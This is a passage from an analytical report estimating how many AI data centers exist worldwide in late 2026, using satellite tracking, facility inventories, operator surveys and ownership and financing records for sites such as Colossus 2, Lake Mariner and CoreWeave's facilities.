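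Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI instead used construction progress for New Carlisle, with a rule of thumb that a building starts running about five months after its roof is finished. The AWS chief's statement about 500,000 chips matched the seven buildings that Epoch thought were running. Cleanview estimated from a separate satellite analysis that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch lists 910 MW of IT power for that month, or nearly 1.1 GW for the whole facility at its default ratio of total power to IT power for Amazon.

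Satellite images are also little help when several companies share a building. xAI has a cluster in a shared data center in Atlanta, and the images don't show which cooling units serve it. Epoch could list the cluster only because documents submitted to a local development authority gave the chip counts, 11,000 H100s and 1,448 A100s. Many smaller AI facilities probably also occupy part of a building, and most will not have public documents that list their chips.

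A finished building may not be running yet. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus at about 760,000 H100e as of late May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* page now gives 419,000 for the same period, so the June figure was about 80 percent too high. Much of the site consists of large tents that looked nearly complete in May. On August 31, an infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on four tents in a group of six. It also showed that turbines with 69 percent of the adjacent power plant's capacity were running. Both signs indicated that about two thirds of the group was in use. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, researchers concluded that some cooling units were off in December 2025 because snow was lying in their fan openings.

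Mistakes about chips can be larger than mistakes about power. In June, Epoch listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. By September, according to Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's dataset, Epoch had cut the figure to 32,000 because it now thought the site used the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows a similar revision for Huawei's Wuhu site on November 6. The site's estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated electrical power barely changed. Outside China, companies disclose more about which chips they buy, so errors of this size are less likely.

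### The totals in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest sites:

| Site | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

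Five sites together have 4.4 GW of IT power, or 28 percent of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites. The other 94 average 120 MW each.

A few days earlier, on November 27, Epoch AI counted 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW and ranked DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia fifth, at 473 MW. The upward revision of Colossus 2 and an additional 205 MW at Prometheus account for most of the increase in the total. Epoch had scheduled the Prometheus increase for November 30 because, according to documents, the site's gas power plants would be ready late in the year. Prometheus's place in the top five therefore depends partly on two power plants having opened on time.

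The count of 99 also includes sites still under construction, so it is not a count of working facilities. In Epoch AI's June table, 17 of the 56 sites had no AI hardware running. The other 39 all met the service threshold of 10,000 H100e, and 25 of them met the major-site threshold of 100,000.

Updating the June table with later changes gives a current minimum of 27 sites. The update removes Zhangbei, because of the revision described above, and adds three Meta sites: Montgomery, Alabama, with 175,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Meta Montgomery* page, and Aiken and Los Lunas, which Epoch AI lists at 147,000 and 134,000. Another four sites were due to pass 100,000 H100e between mid-June and mid-August. If they kept to schedule, the count is now 31.

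Both figures use June estimates for most sites and include only three of the more than 40 sites that Epoch has added since. The number of tracked sites that now meet the major-site threshold is therefore probably in the thirties and could be a little above 40. If the estimates are off by up to a factor of 1.4, five of the 27 sites could be below the threshold because they have less than 140,000 H100e, and at least seven other sites with between 71,000 and 100,000 could be above it.

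### Growth of the largest site, and what comes next

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times as much by late November 2026, which fits the trend almost exactly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview reports that the record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. Computing power at the largest site therefore grows about 3.3-fold a year while its IT power grows 2.3-fold, because chips are becoming more efficient.

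Much of the growth planned for 2027 and 2028 is at sites that already have buildings running. The table combines Epoch AI's November 6 ranking with later or more detailed pages for individual sites, including Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* page of November 27.

| Site | IT power in late November 2026 | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 737 MW in February 2027, 2,263 MW in May 2028 |
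| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in March 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | under construction | 1,117 MW at the end of 2028, 2,064 MW a year later |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 1,022 MW in July 2028 |

Fairwater Atlanta is missing because Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* page projects no further growth there.

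Epoch AI estimated the dates with fairly simple reasoning. At Fairwater Wisconsin, builders were preparing the ground for nine more buildings in May 2026, so Epoch AI added an average construction time of two years. At New Carlisle, it added the 22 months that earlier buildings had taken to finish from a similar stage. Electricity is the limiting factor at Hyperion, so Epoch AI uses the dates when the local utility expects to finish new gas power plants. Only three weeks before that update, Epoch AI had projected 1,632 MW for Hyperion in 2028.

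Past forecasts suggest that such dates are too early more often than too late. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. Its later timelines, with its usual ratios of total to IT power, allow a comparison:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
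| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | below 1 GW, no growth planned |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | still below 1 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Epoch was more accurate about which site would lead. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and Colossus 2 now has slightly more.

Longer-range forecasts have changed more. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would use 3.3 GW by late 2027, with four very large buildings. The current plan has 11 buildings, finishes in 2028, and includes 2,263 MW of IT power, which would mean about 2.7 GW for the whole facility. Plans can also fall through after construction starts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and that Lordstown, Ohio, where another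 Stargate site is being built, has banned future data centers.

### What lies outside the database

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch divides the computing power it has located by the computing power chipmakers have sold. Its calculation for March 2026, reproduced in *Largest AI Data Center*, divided 5.2 million H100 equivalents at tracked sites by the 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025, which gave 26 percent. The three-month gap allows time for buyers to install their chips. The share has risen since March mainly because Epoch has found more sites.

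The interval is wide partly because both numbers are uncertain. Chipmakers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, and some chips spend more than three months in warehouses or half-finished buildings. Any error in the cooling and chip models also affects the tracked total.

Coverage refers to computing power, but it can be converted into an amount of electricity if the untracked chips are assumed to be as efficient as the tracked ones:

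15.7 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 34.1 GW in the world

34.1 GW − 15.7 GW ≈ 18.4 GW outside the database

Thirty-four gigawatts of IT power means about 44 GW with cooling and other overheads. This total is at least plausible, because in July 2026 Epoch AI described AI's worldwide power use as comparable to that of New York State, whose peak demand it puts at around 31 GW, and the stock of chips has grown since. The check is weak, however, because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on chip sales.

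Converting gigawatts to a number of sites requires an average site size, which nobody has measured. The table gives the number of sites for three assumed sizes, each at the central estimate of coverage and at both ends of the interval.

| Coverage | Power outside the database | Sites averaging 50 MW | Sites averaging 20 MW | Sites averaging 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 4.2 GW | about 80 | about 210 | about 420 |
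| 46% | 18.4 GW | about 370 | about 920 | about 1,840 |
| 30% | 36.6 GW | about 730 | about 1,830 | about 3,660 |

The highest number in the table is more than 40 times the lowest. Within each row, the difference comes from the assumed size of the missing sites, for which there is little evidence. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the ones it has missed should be smaller on average, and it says that many sites below 100 MW are hard to find. But it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and some of those are large. A few dozen old campuses of 100 MW each would account for several gigawatts, which would considerably lower the estimated number of missing sites.

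Assuming equal efficiency probably underestimates the missing power, because sites from before 2024 are more likely to have older, less efficient chips. If all the untracked capacity were H100s, it would need about 29 GW instead of 18.

Counting in H100e avoids that problem and gives an upper limit on the number of untracked sites that could meet the service threshold. According to Globaia, the tracked sites had 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 GW in September, or about 1,050 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the 15.7 GW tracked in late November would hold 16.5 million H100e, leaving about 19 million elsewhere. If owners had divided all 19 million into sites of exactly 10,000 H100e, there would be about 1,900 such sites. The limit is about 440 if coverage is 79 percent and 3,900 if it is 30 percent.

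The number of untracked sites that meet the service threshold must be well below whichever limit applies. Some of the missing chips are in university clusters, company server rooms and other places with far fewer than 10,000 H100e, which don't count. Others are in sites several times larger than the threshold, each of which counts only once but has the capacity of several smaller qualifying sites. Chip sales can't show how the missing capacity divides between these small and large sites.

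## Counting from inventories, surveys and company disclosures

Researchers can also start with lists of all data centers and estimate how many contain accelerators. Such lists include thousands of sites that nobody has examined by satellite, but there is much less evidence about each one.

### An inventory of nearly 10,000 data centers

In November 2026, Xie and colleagues published one of the broadest inventories. They collected more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence from operators, governments, utilities and other sources, and used commercial directories to find candidate sites. After merging overlapping records, they counted 9,946 data centers of all kinds.

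Public records rarely show whether a data center runs AI, hosts websites or streams video. The team found 2,280 records related to AI, covering 451 candidate sites, but the evidence was specific enough to confirm AI use at only 181 of them.

To find more data centers with AI, the team trained a classifier. Classifiers normally learn from both positive and negative examples, but there was no reliable list of data centers without AI, since a site with no public evidence of AI may have a secretive owner. The team therefore used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the confirmed sites as positive examples and all the others as unknown.

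The model is a gradient-boosted decision tree, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are a facility's power capacity, size, rack density, type of cooling and PUE. From these it learned which combinations are common among confirmed AI sites, and the team turned the combinations into simple rules. A rule might, for instance, require both liquid cooling and a rack density above a certain level. The team then tested each rule on companies that the model had not seen in training:

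enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share among all sites in the test

For example, if 18 percent of the sites that a rule selected had confirmed AI use, compared with 1.8 percent overall (181 out of 9,946), the enrichment would be 10. The rule would be useful, but the other 82 percent would still be unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the model as a screen that finds likely sites, not as a test that sorts AI sites from the rest.

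The team repeated the classification 5,000 times with small random changes and weighted each borderline facility by the share of runs that put it in the AI group. A facility put there in 3,000 runs would get a weight of 0.6. Confirmed sites get a weight of 1.

The result is 391 AI-oriented facilities, including those that companies plan to open by 2030. They make up 4 percent of the inventory but would have 29 percent of its power capacity in 2030, or 48.5 GW. They would average roughly 124 MW each, compared with about 12 MW for the other data centers.

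The 391 AI-oriented facilities include sites that don't exist yet, so the number operating in late 2026 must be lower. Xie and colleagues don't give that number. Much of the planned capacity is also speculative. Four campuses account for 10.1 GW of the 2030 total. Epoch lists one of them, Abilene, as running and another, Meta's Hyperion, as under construction. A third, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, has an undisclosed operator.

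The classifier could also miss older data centers that hold many AI chips. It was trained on facilities whose owners or builders had released details, and these are probably newer and larger than average. A server with eight H100s needs about 12 kilowatts, which many ordinary data centers can supply and cool with air. A company with a few hundred such servers in an older building could have thousands of H100e without any of the features that the classifier uses to identify AI sites.

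### Why the inventory's power total is so high

Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented facilities had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024. Chip sales suggest a lower figure. Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2025, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it was about 7.8 million H100e at the end of 2024. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, the same as an H100, that stock would have needed about 12 GW.

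This comparison is rough. Older chips such as the A100 need about twice as much power per H100e, so the true figure for 2024 may have been higher than 12 GW. But the 12 GW covers every AI chip sold, including those in warehouses and in buildings the inventory didn't identify. A few hundred identified sites shouldn't need more power than all those chips combined.

The main explanation is that the inventory counts the full capacity of mixed-use buildings. If a cloud company fills one 10 MW hall of a 60 MW data center with accelerators, the inventory can class the building as AI-oriented and count all 60 MW. The weights don't correct for this, because they reflect how strong the evidence is that a facility is AI-oriented, not how much of its electricity goes to AI.

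The team's method for estimating power makes the problem worse. It uses the first available figure from a ranked list, which starts with reported IT power or confirmed power for the whole site, followed by the number of racks and the floor area. The number of accelerators comes last. This order suits the study's purpose, which was to estimate buildings' electricity use. But for a mixed-use building, a known chip count has no effect on the total if the building's power has also been reported.

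The 13.8 GW also measures capacity, not consumption. The same facilities used 57.2 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 6.5 GW, or a little under half of their capacity. Part of the difference comes from the model's assumption that new sites take time to reach full load.

### Two earlier counts

*Compute at Scale* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimates the number of data centers of all kinds by size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites their estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with a 70 percent confidence interval. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low because it missed company-owned data centers and Chinese facilities. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 MW. Xie and colleagues' inventory lists 9,946, just below that range, which suggests that the inventory is missing many small sites.

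A 10 MW data center can meet the service threshold only with recent chips, so a count of data centers above 10 MW is not a reliable count of sites that meet it. That much power supports about 3,400 H100e of A100s or 6,700 H100s, so a 10 MW site in 2023 would have fallen short even if it had contained only accelerators. Most of the data centers in the estimate presumably had few accelerators or none.

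Pilz and Heim later helped compile a list of AI systems for Epoch AI, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The team searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used a language model to pick out the systems mentioned in the articles, and added systems from existing lists such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand. The list contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

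A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system, so the minimum size kept rising. The leader in January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s, and a system with fewer than 300 of those chips could qualify. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, and a new system needed about 2,000 H100e. Even that is only a fifth of the service threshold, so a cluster could be among the 500 and still be too small to serve a frontier model at scale.

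Pilz and colleagues compared the list with chip production and found that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing performance as of March 2025. Coverage was uneven. The list included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, because companies like to announce those, but few of Google's TPU systems, because Google says little about where it deploys them. An inference cluster that no company had publicly mentioned was very unlikely to appear.

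Epoch AI has since retired the list and refers readers to its satellite-based database, which has a fifth as many entries but covers a much larger share of world capacity.

### What counts as a hyperscale data center

The industry's most widely cited count comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that hyperscale companies operated 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, with 48 percent of the world's data center capacity. That was about 20 percent more than the 1,136 they had a year earlier, according to the firm's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025).

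Synergy Research Group uses "hyperscale" more broadly than this reference does. Its *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) covers 21 cloud and internet companies, including the largest in search, social media, e-commerce and gaming. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 57 percent of the capacity, but the list also includes Apple and Tencent. Synergy classifies a data center as hyperscale by its size and operator, so the building may hold accelerators or ordinary servers that store photographs, process orders and run search engines.

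Many of the buildings are also older than today's AI industry. Synergy found that the number of hyperscale data centers doubled in the five years to the end of 2024, so about 570 were already open at the end of 2019, before Nvidia released the A100. Unless many have closed, they make up about 40 percent of the current total. Their owners can install new accelerators, but liquid cooling and racks of more than 100 kilowatts would often require major work on the power and cooling systems. An owner with land and a grid connection elsewhere may prefer to construct a new building there.

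The planned data centers look more like AI sites. Synergy Research Group counted 915 future hyperscale data centers in August 2026. A month earlier, its *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counted almost 1,500 large data centers planned by companies of all kinds. Almost half of those are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT capacity. The average American project is therefore at least 60 MW, enough for about 60,000 H100e at the usual ratio of about 1 kW each, if accelerators fill the whole building.

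The count of 1,360 existing hyperscale data centers can still help limit the number of sites that meet the service threshold. Subtracting the 99 sites in Epoch's database leaves about 1,260, though this is crude because some of the 99 belong to other kinds of company and some are still under construction. Roughly 19 million H100e are outside the database. Even if the remaining hyperscale data centers held all of them, the average would be about 15,000 H100e per site, not far above the threshold of 10,000. Some of these chips belong to smaller firms, and companies concentrate accelerators at certain sites, so a large share of hyperscale data centers must fall below the threshold.

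### What operators report

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys the people who own and run them. Its *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the 801 respondents to its 2026 survey work for companies that run data centers for their own use, and 21 percent work for colocation providers, which rent out space for other companies' computers. Only 6 percent work for cloud, hosting or software providers. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the largest AI sites, though it is useful for studying the smaller ones that satellite searches miss.

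The power a facility can deliver to one rack limits which accelerators it can use. The table shows the densest rack in each respondent's data center in 2026, with an example of what such a rack could hold. The examples assume that a B300 uses about as much power as a GB300, so that a server with eight B300s needs about 16 kilowatts.

| Densest rack | Share of data centers | Nvidia hardware it could hold |
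|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kW | 25% | no 8-GPU H100 or B300 server |
| 10 to 19 kW | 36% | one 8-GPU H100 server, or a B300 server near the top of the range |
| 20 to 49 kW | 26% | one or two 8-GPU B300 servers |
| 50 kW or more | 13% | three or more B300 servers, or a GB300 rack if it can deliver about 140 kW |

At least 39 percent of these data centers can therefore power a server that can hold a very large open model, though they may not have one. When asked what drives their densest racks, 59 percent of respondents named business applications such as databases, while 21 percent named generative AI training and 21 percent named generative AI inference. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that AI training and other high-performance computing become the leading reasons only above 50 kilowatts. Rack density is therefore weak evidence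 of AI unless it is very high, which is another reason for caution about inventories that use it to identify AI sites.

AI is spreading through ordinary data centers. The share of respondents who named generative AI inference as a reason for dense racks rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. But Donnellan and colleagues describe dedicated AI facilities as few compared with conventional data centers, and the most common rack in a typical respondent's facility draws only 4 or 5 kilowatts.

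In a separate survey about AI, Uptime Institute (2025) found that 32 percent of operators hosted AI inference in May 2025 and another 45 percent planned to. *Inference* here covers both a bank running a small fraud detection model on two GPUs and a data center full of GB300s. Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reports that more organizations were training models in 2026 and that the work was spread over several types of facility. However, training can also mean adjusting a small model on one server.

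Uptime's percentages can't simply be applied to all the world's data centers, because its respondents work at unusually large ones. In 2023, 12 percent of their facilities had at least 30 MW of IT capacity. Pilz and Heim's ranges for the same year imply that only between 1 and 13 percent of data centers above 0.1 MW had at least 10 MW. By 2026, the share of Uptime's respondents with 30 MW or more had doubled to 24 percent.

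### Cloud regions and model tables

Cloud companies' own statements may provide a minimum count, because a company is unlikely to list a region that it doesn't operate. In July 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had more than 400 data centers in 70 regions, or about six per region. If Microsoft and Synergy count in the same way, Microsoft has nearly 30 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers. But these figures don't show how many of the regions or data centers contain accelerators.

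The providers' tables of available models list each model that the provider offers and the regions where customers can use it. A region listed for a current frontier model may not have the hardware to run it, because the region may be only where the customer's request enters the provider's network.

Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers, has an option called cross-region inference. The customer sends a request to one region, and Amazon runs the model in whichever of several regions has free capacity. Microsoft and Google offer similar options that can send a request anywhere in the world they run the model. A provider's table can therefore list a model as available in a region even if none of that region's data centers holds a copy of it.

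Routing requests this way is practical because text files are small. A prompt of 142,000 tokens, the median in the coding benchmark described earlier, is well under a megabyte. Sending it to another continent adds a fraction of a second, which matters little when the answer takes many seconds to generate. The provider can then put its scarce accelerators where it has power for them and keep them busy as demand rises and falls in different time zones.

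Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, require processing to stay in one country or region. If a provider promises to run a model entirely within a region, at least one data center there must hold a full copy. Counting those regions would give a minimum number of facilities, but only for the single-copy threshold, since one rack or even one server might be enough to keep the promise. The table would not distinguish a region with 50,000 accelerators from one with 72.

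### How many sites pass each threshold

None of these sources counts sites by H100e, so an estimate has to combine them with the satellite data and chip sales.

At least 27 tracked sites meet the major-site threshold of 100,000 H100e, and the number could be a little above 40. Epoch is still finding large sites quickly. Its database had just over 60 sites in July (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*) and 99 at the end of November. If half of the 19 million untracked H100e were in sites that averaged 150,000, there would be about 60 more major sites. This is probably too many, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first. Adding them to the tracked major sites therefore gives a reasonable upper limit of about 100.

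The service threshold depends more on assumptions. If the same share of Epoch's 99 sites is running as in June, when 39 of 56 were and all 39 qualified, the database includes about 70 that qualify. The number of untracked sites depends on how much of the missing capacity is in sites above the threshold and on how large those sites are:

low case: 40% of 19 million ÷ 50,000 H100e per site ≈ 150 sites

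high case: 80% of 19 million ÷ 25,000 H100e per site ≈ 610 sites

The percentages and average sizes are judgments, not measurements. Combined with the tracked sites, they give a total of roughly 200 to 700 sites. Xie and colleagues' inventory lists 181 confirmed AI sites, just below this range, and 391 when planned sites are included, which is within it. Neither count uses a threshold in H100e, so the agreement is only weak support for the estimate. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because 700 sites would equal about half the number of all hyperscale data centers, many of which are old or do other work.

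For a single copy, the same two cases leave between 3.8 million and 11.4 million H100e outside the qualifying sites. Some of these chips are not yet in use. If the rest were in sites averaging 1,000 H100e, there would be several thousand such sites, possibly more than 10,000. Rack density gives a second estimate: if 13 percent of Pilz and Heim's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers had a rack of 50 kilowatts or more, that would be 1,300 to 3,900 data centers. Uptime's sample leans toward large facilities, which biases this estimate upward, but a single B300 server doesn't need such a dense rack, which biases it downward.

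The table gives the combined estimates for early December 2026. Each row includes the sites in the rows below it. The single-copy row covers places with enough hardware to run a large open model. Far fewer have permission to hold a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| Threshold | Plausible number of sites | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy, about 20 to 180 H100e | 1,000 to 10,000 | Counts of all data centers, surveys of rack density, and chips left over from larger sites | Low: the true number could be outside the range |
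| Service, 10,000 H100e | 200 to 700 | About 70 tracked sites, plus an estimate from untracked chips | High that there are more than 39, low to moderate for the range |
| Major site, 100,000 H100e | 30 to 100 | At least 27 tracked sites, plus an allowance for those not yet found | Moderate: good for the lower end, weaker for the upper end |

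## Who owns the building, who owns the chips and who uses them

News reports may name any of several companies as the owner of an AI data center. One firm may own the land and the building, another the accelerators, and a third may rent the accelerators to run its models. An operator keeps the machines working, and lenders often have a claim on the building, the chips or both. A list of Oracle's data centers and a list of OpenAI's can therefore contain the same site, and adding the two lists would count it twice.

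### What each party can decide

At Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State, different companies own the buildings, rent them and use their computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), project companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion to construct and own the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents each building for an initial ten years once TeraWulf delivers it, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

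The chips have a different owner. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The systems are for Lake Mariner and four other sites with similar contracts.

| Role | What it decides | Who has it at Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | When the building opens, how much power it supplies, who gets the next lease | TeraWulf's project companies |
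| Operator | Installation, maintenance and repairs | Fluidstack |
| Chip owner | Who rents the accelerators, and on what terms | AI XPV Platform, for the TPUs |
| User | Which models run, and for what purpose | Anthropic |
| Lenders and guarantors | Very little, unless somebody stops paying | Institutional investors, Google and Broadcom |

The user normally has the most say over what runs on the machines. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says the cloud company gives customers direct access to whole servers, which they can switch between training and inference. The owners of the building and the chips mainly have the power to stop the work. CoreWeave warns that in some buildings it leases, the landlord controls the backup generators and fuel tanks, so it would depend on the landlord to restore power after an outage.

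When a cloud company sells access to another company's model, either company could reasonably count as the user of the chips. For example, if a business buys access to an OpenAI model from Microsoft, Microsoft runs the model on capacity that OpenAI may be unable to move to its own research. In these cases, Epoch AI counts the chips toward the model developer's total only if the developer pays for them. It therefore includes the chips that run Anthropic's models on Amazon's and Google's clouds in Anthropic's total, but excludes the Microsoft chips from OpenAI's.

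Lenders and guarantors matter only after a default, when they could affect who controls the building and the chips. If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs, Broadcom, which supplies them and guarantees most of the debt, could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If Fluidstack stopped paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the building's lease. If both defaulted, Google could end up controlling the building and Broadcom the chips inside it.

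### Four sites

The table names the parties at four of the best-known sites.

| Site | Buildings | Chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Crusoe (developer) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's AI division | Anthropic |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (under construction) | Joint venture of Meta and outside investors | Meta | Meta |

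OpenAI rents the chips at Abilene, usually called OpenAI's site, from Oracle. Crusoe, the site's developer, chose a different customer for its project next door. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as both owner and user of the chips in that project, so Oracle and Microsoft, which are competing cloud companies, will have chips in neighboring buildings by the same developer.

Amazon owns the building and the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic appears to be the user. The evidence for this is good but indirect. News organizations have widely reported that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes on that basis that Anthropic is its only or main user. Epoch is less sure about a large Amazon site in Mississippi, where it cites an industry analyst's claim that the capacity is Anthropic's. Its table of sites lists Anthropic as the user of both, without marking the Mississippi entry as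 less certain.

Colossus 1 got a new user in 2026 but kept the same owner. On May 6, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The terms became public two weeks later because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its large contracts. According to the filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. The payments would total about $44 billion over the full term, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

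Before May 2026, xAI presumably used all of Colossus 1 itself. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as the user even in rows dated 2024, apparently because it applies the current user to every date. An estimate of Anthropic's 2024 hardware based on the table would therefore be far too high.

Outside investors will own part of Meta's Hyperion site through a joint venture, according to Epoch AI. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the venture and Meta 20 percent, and that Meta would lease the finished buildings. The venture pays for the buildings and their long-lived power and cooling equipment, while Meta is responsible for the chips. Meta alone can therefore decide what runs at Hyperion, even if investors own most of the site.

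### A neocloud's filings

A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. CoreWeave is a useful example because it has been publicly traded since 2025 and must publish detailed accounts. The figures for its data centers come from its annual filing.

| End of year | Data centers | Active power | Average per data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | about 70 MW | 7 MW |
| 2024 | 32 | about 360 MW | 11 MW |
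| 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | 20 MW |

If the active power is IT power and the chips are all H100s, 20 MW supports about 13,000 H100e, just above the service threshold. CoreWeave says its facilities range from large training sites to smaller ones that run inference close to customers. Many of the 43 facilities are therefore probably below the threshold.

CoreWeave had 3.1 GW under contract at the end of 2025, more than three times what it had running. By mid-2026 it had 1.5 GW active and about 3.7 GW under contract, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. Contracted power is a poor measure of current capacity because much of it is for buildings that landlords have not finished.

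At the time of the annual filing, CoreWeave leased or licensed space in all its data centers and owned none of them. It had only begun to develop its own, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. In November 2025, CoreWeave announced delays caused by a data center provider that was late in delivering buildings. All of CoreWeave's GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia's chips.

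Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from a few large customers. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of it in 2025, according to a filing quoted in *Primary documents*, a collection of the company's disclosures. In the first quarter of 2026, the top two customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent. CoreWeave did not name them, but Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Future revenue should be more spread out, since no customer had more than 35 percent of the contracted backlog at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier.

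Epoch AI points out that Microsoft also resells some neocloud capacity to its own customers. A single accelerator can therefore be in a landlord's building, belong to CoreWeave, be rented out through Microsoft's cloud and run a program for a company that has never dealt with CoreWeave.

Lenders have a large stake in this business. CoreWeave pays for most of its hardware with loans tied to particular equipment and contracts. Most of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so customers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it, for about five years on average. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest costs of $846 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest was therefore 23 percent of revenue. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new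 unsecured debt for now*, reported that the company would take on no more unsecured debt for now. If CoreWeave keeps borrowing, lenders will probably get claims on a growing share of its fleet.

### How much the leading developers used

Ownership records contain little information about how much computing power a developer like OpenAI can use. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers that it believes have the most. The figures are for the end of 2025 and cover research, training and inference.

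| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were operating at the time, so the five developers used about 38 percent. The share would be 27 percent if all five were at the bottom of their intervals and 55 percent if all were at the top, but both extremes are unlikely.

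The 16 million figure is also uncertain, because it depends on buyers taking three months to install new chips. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be just over half, though this overstates the effect because slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

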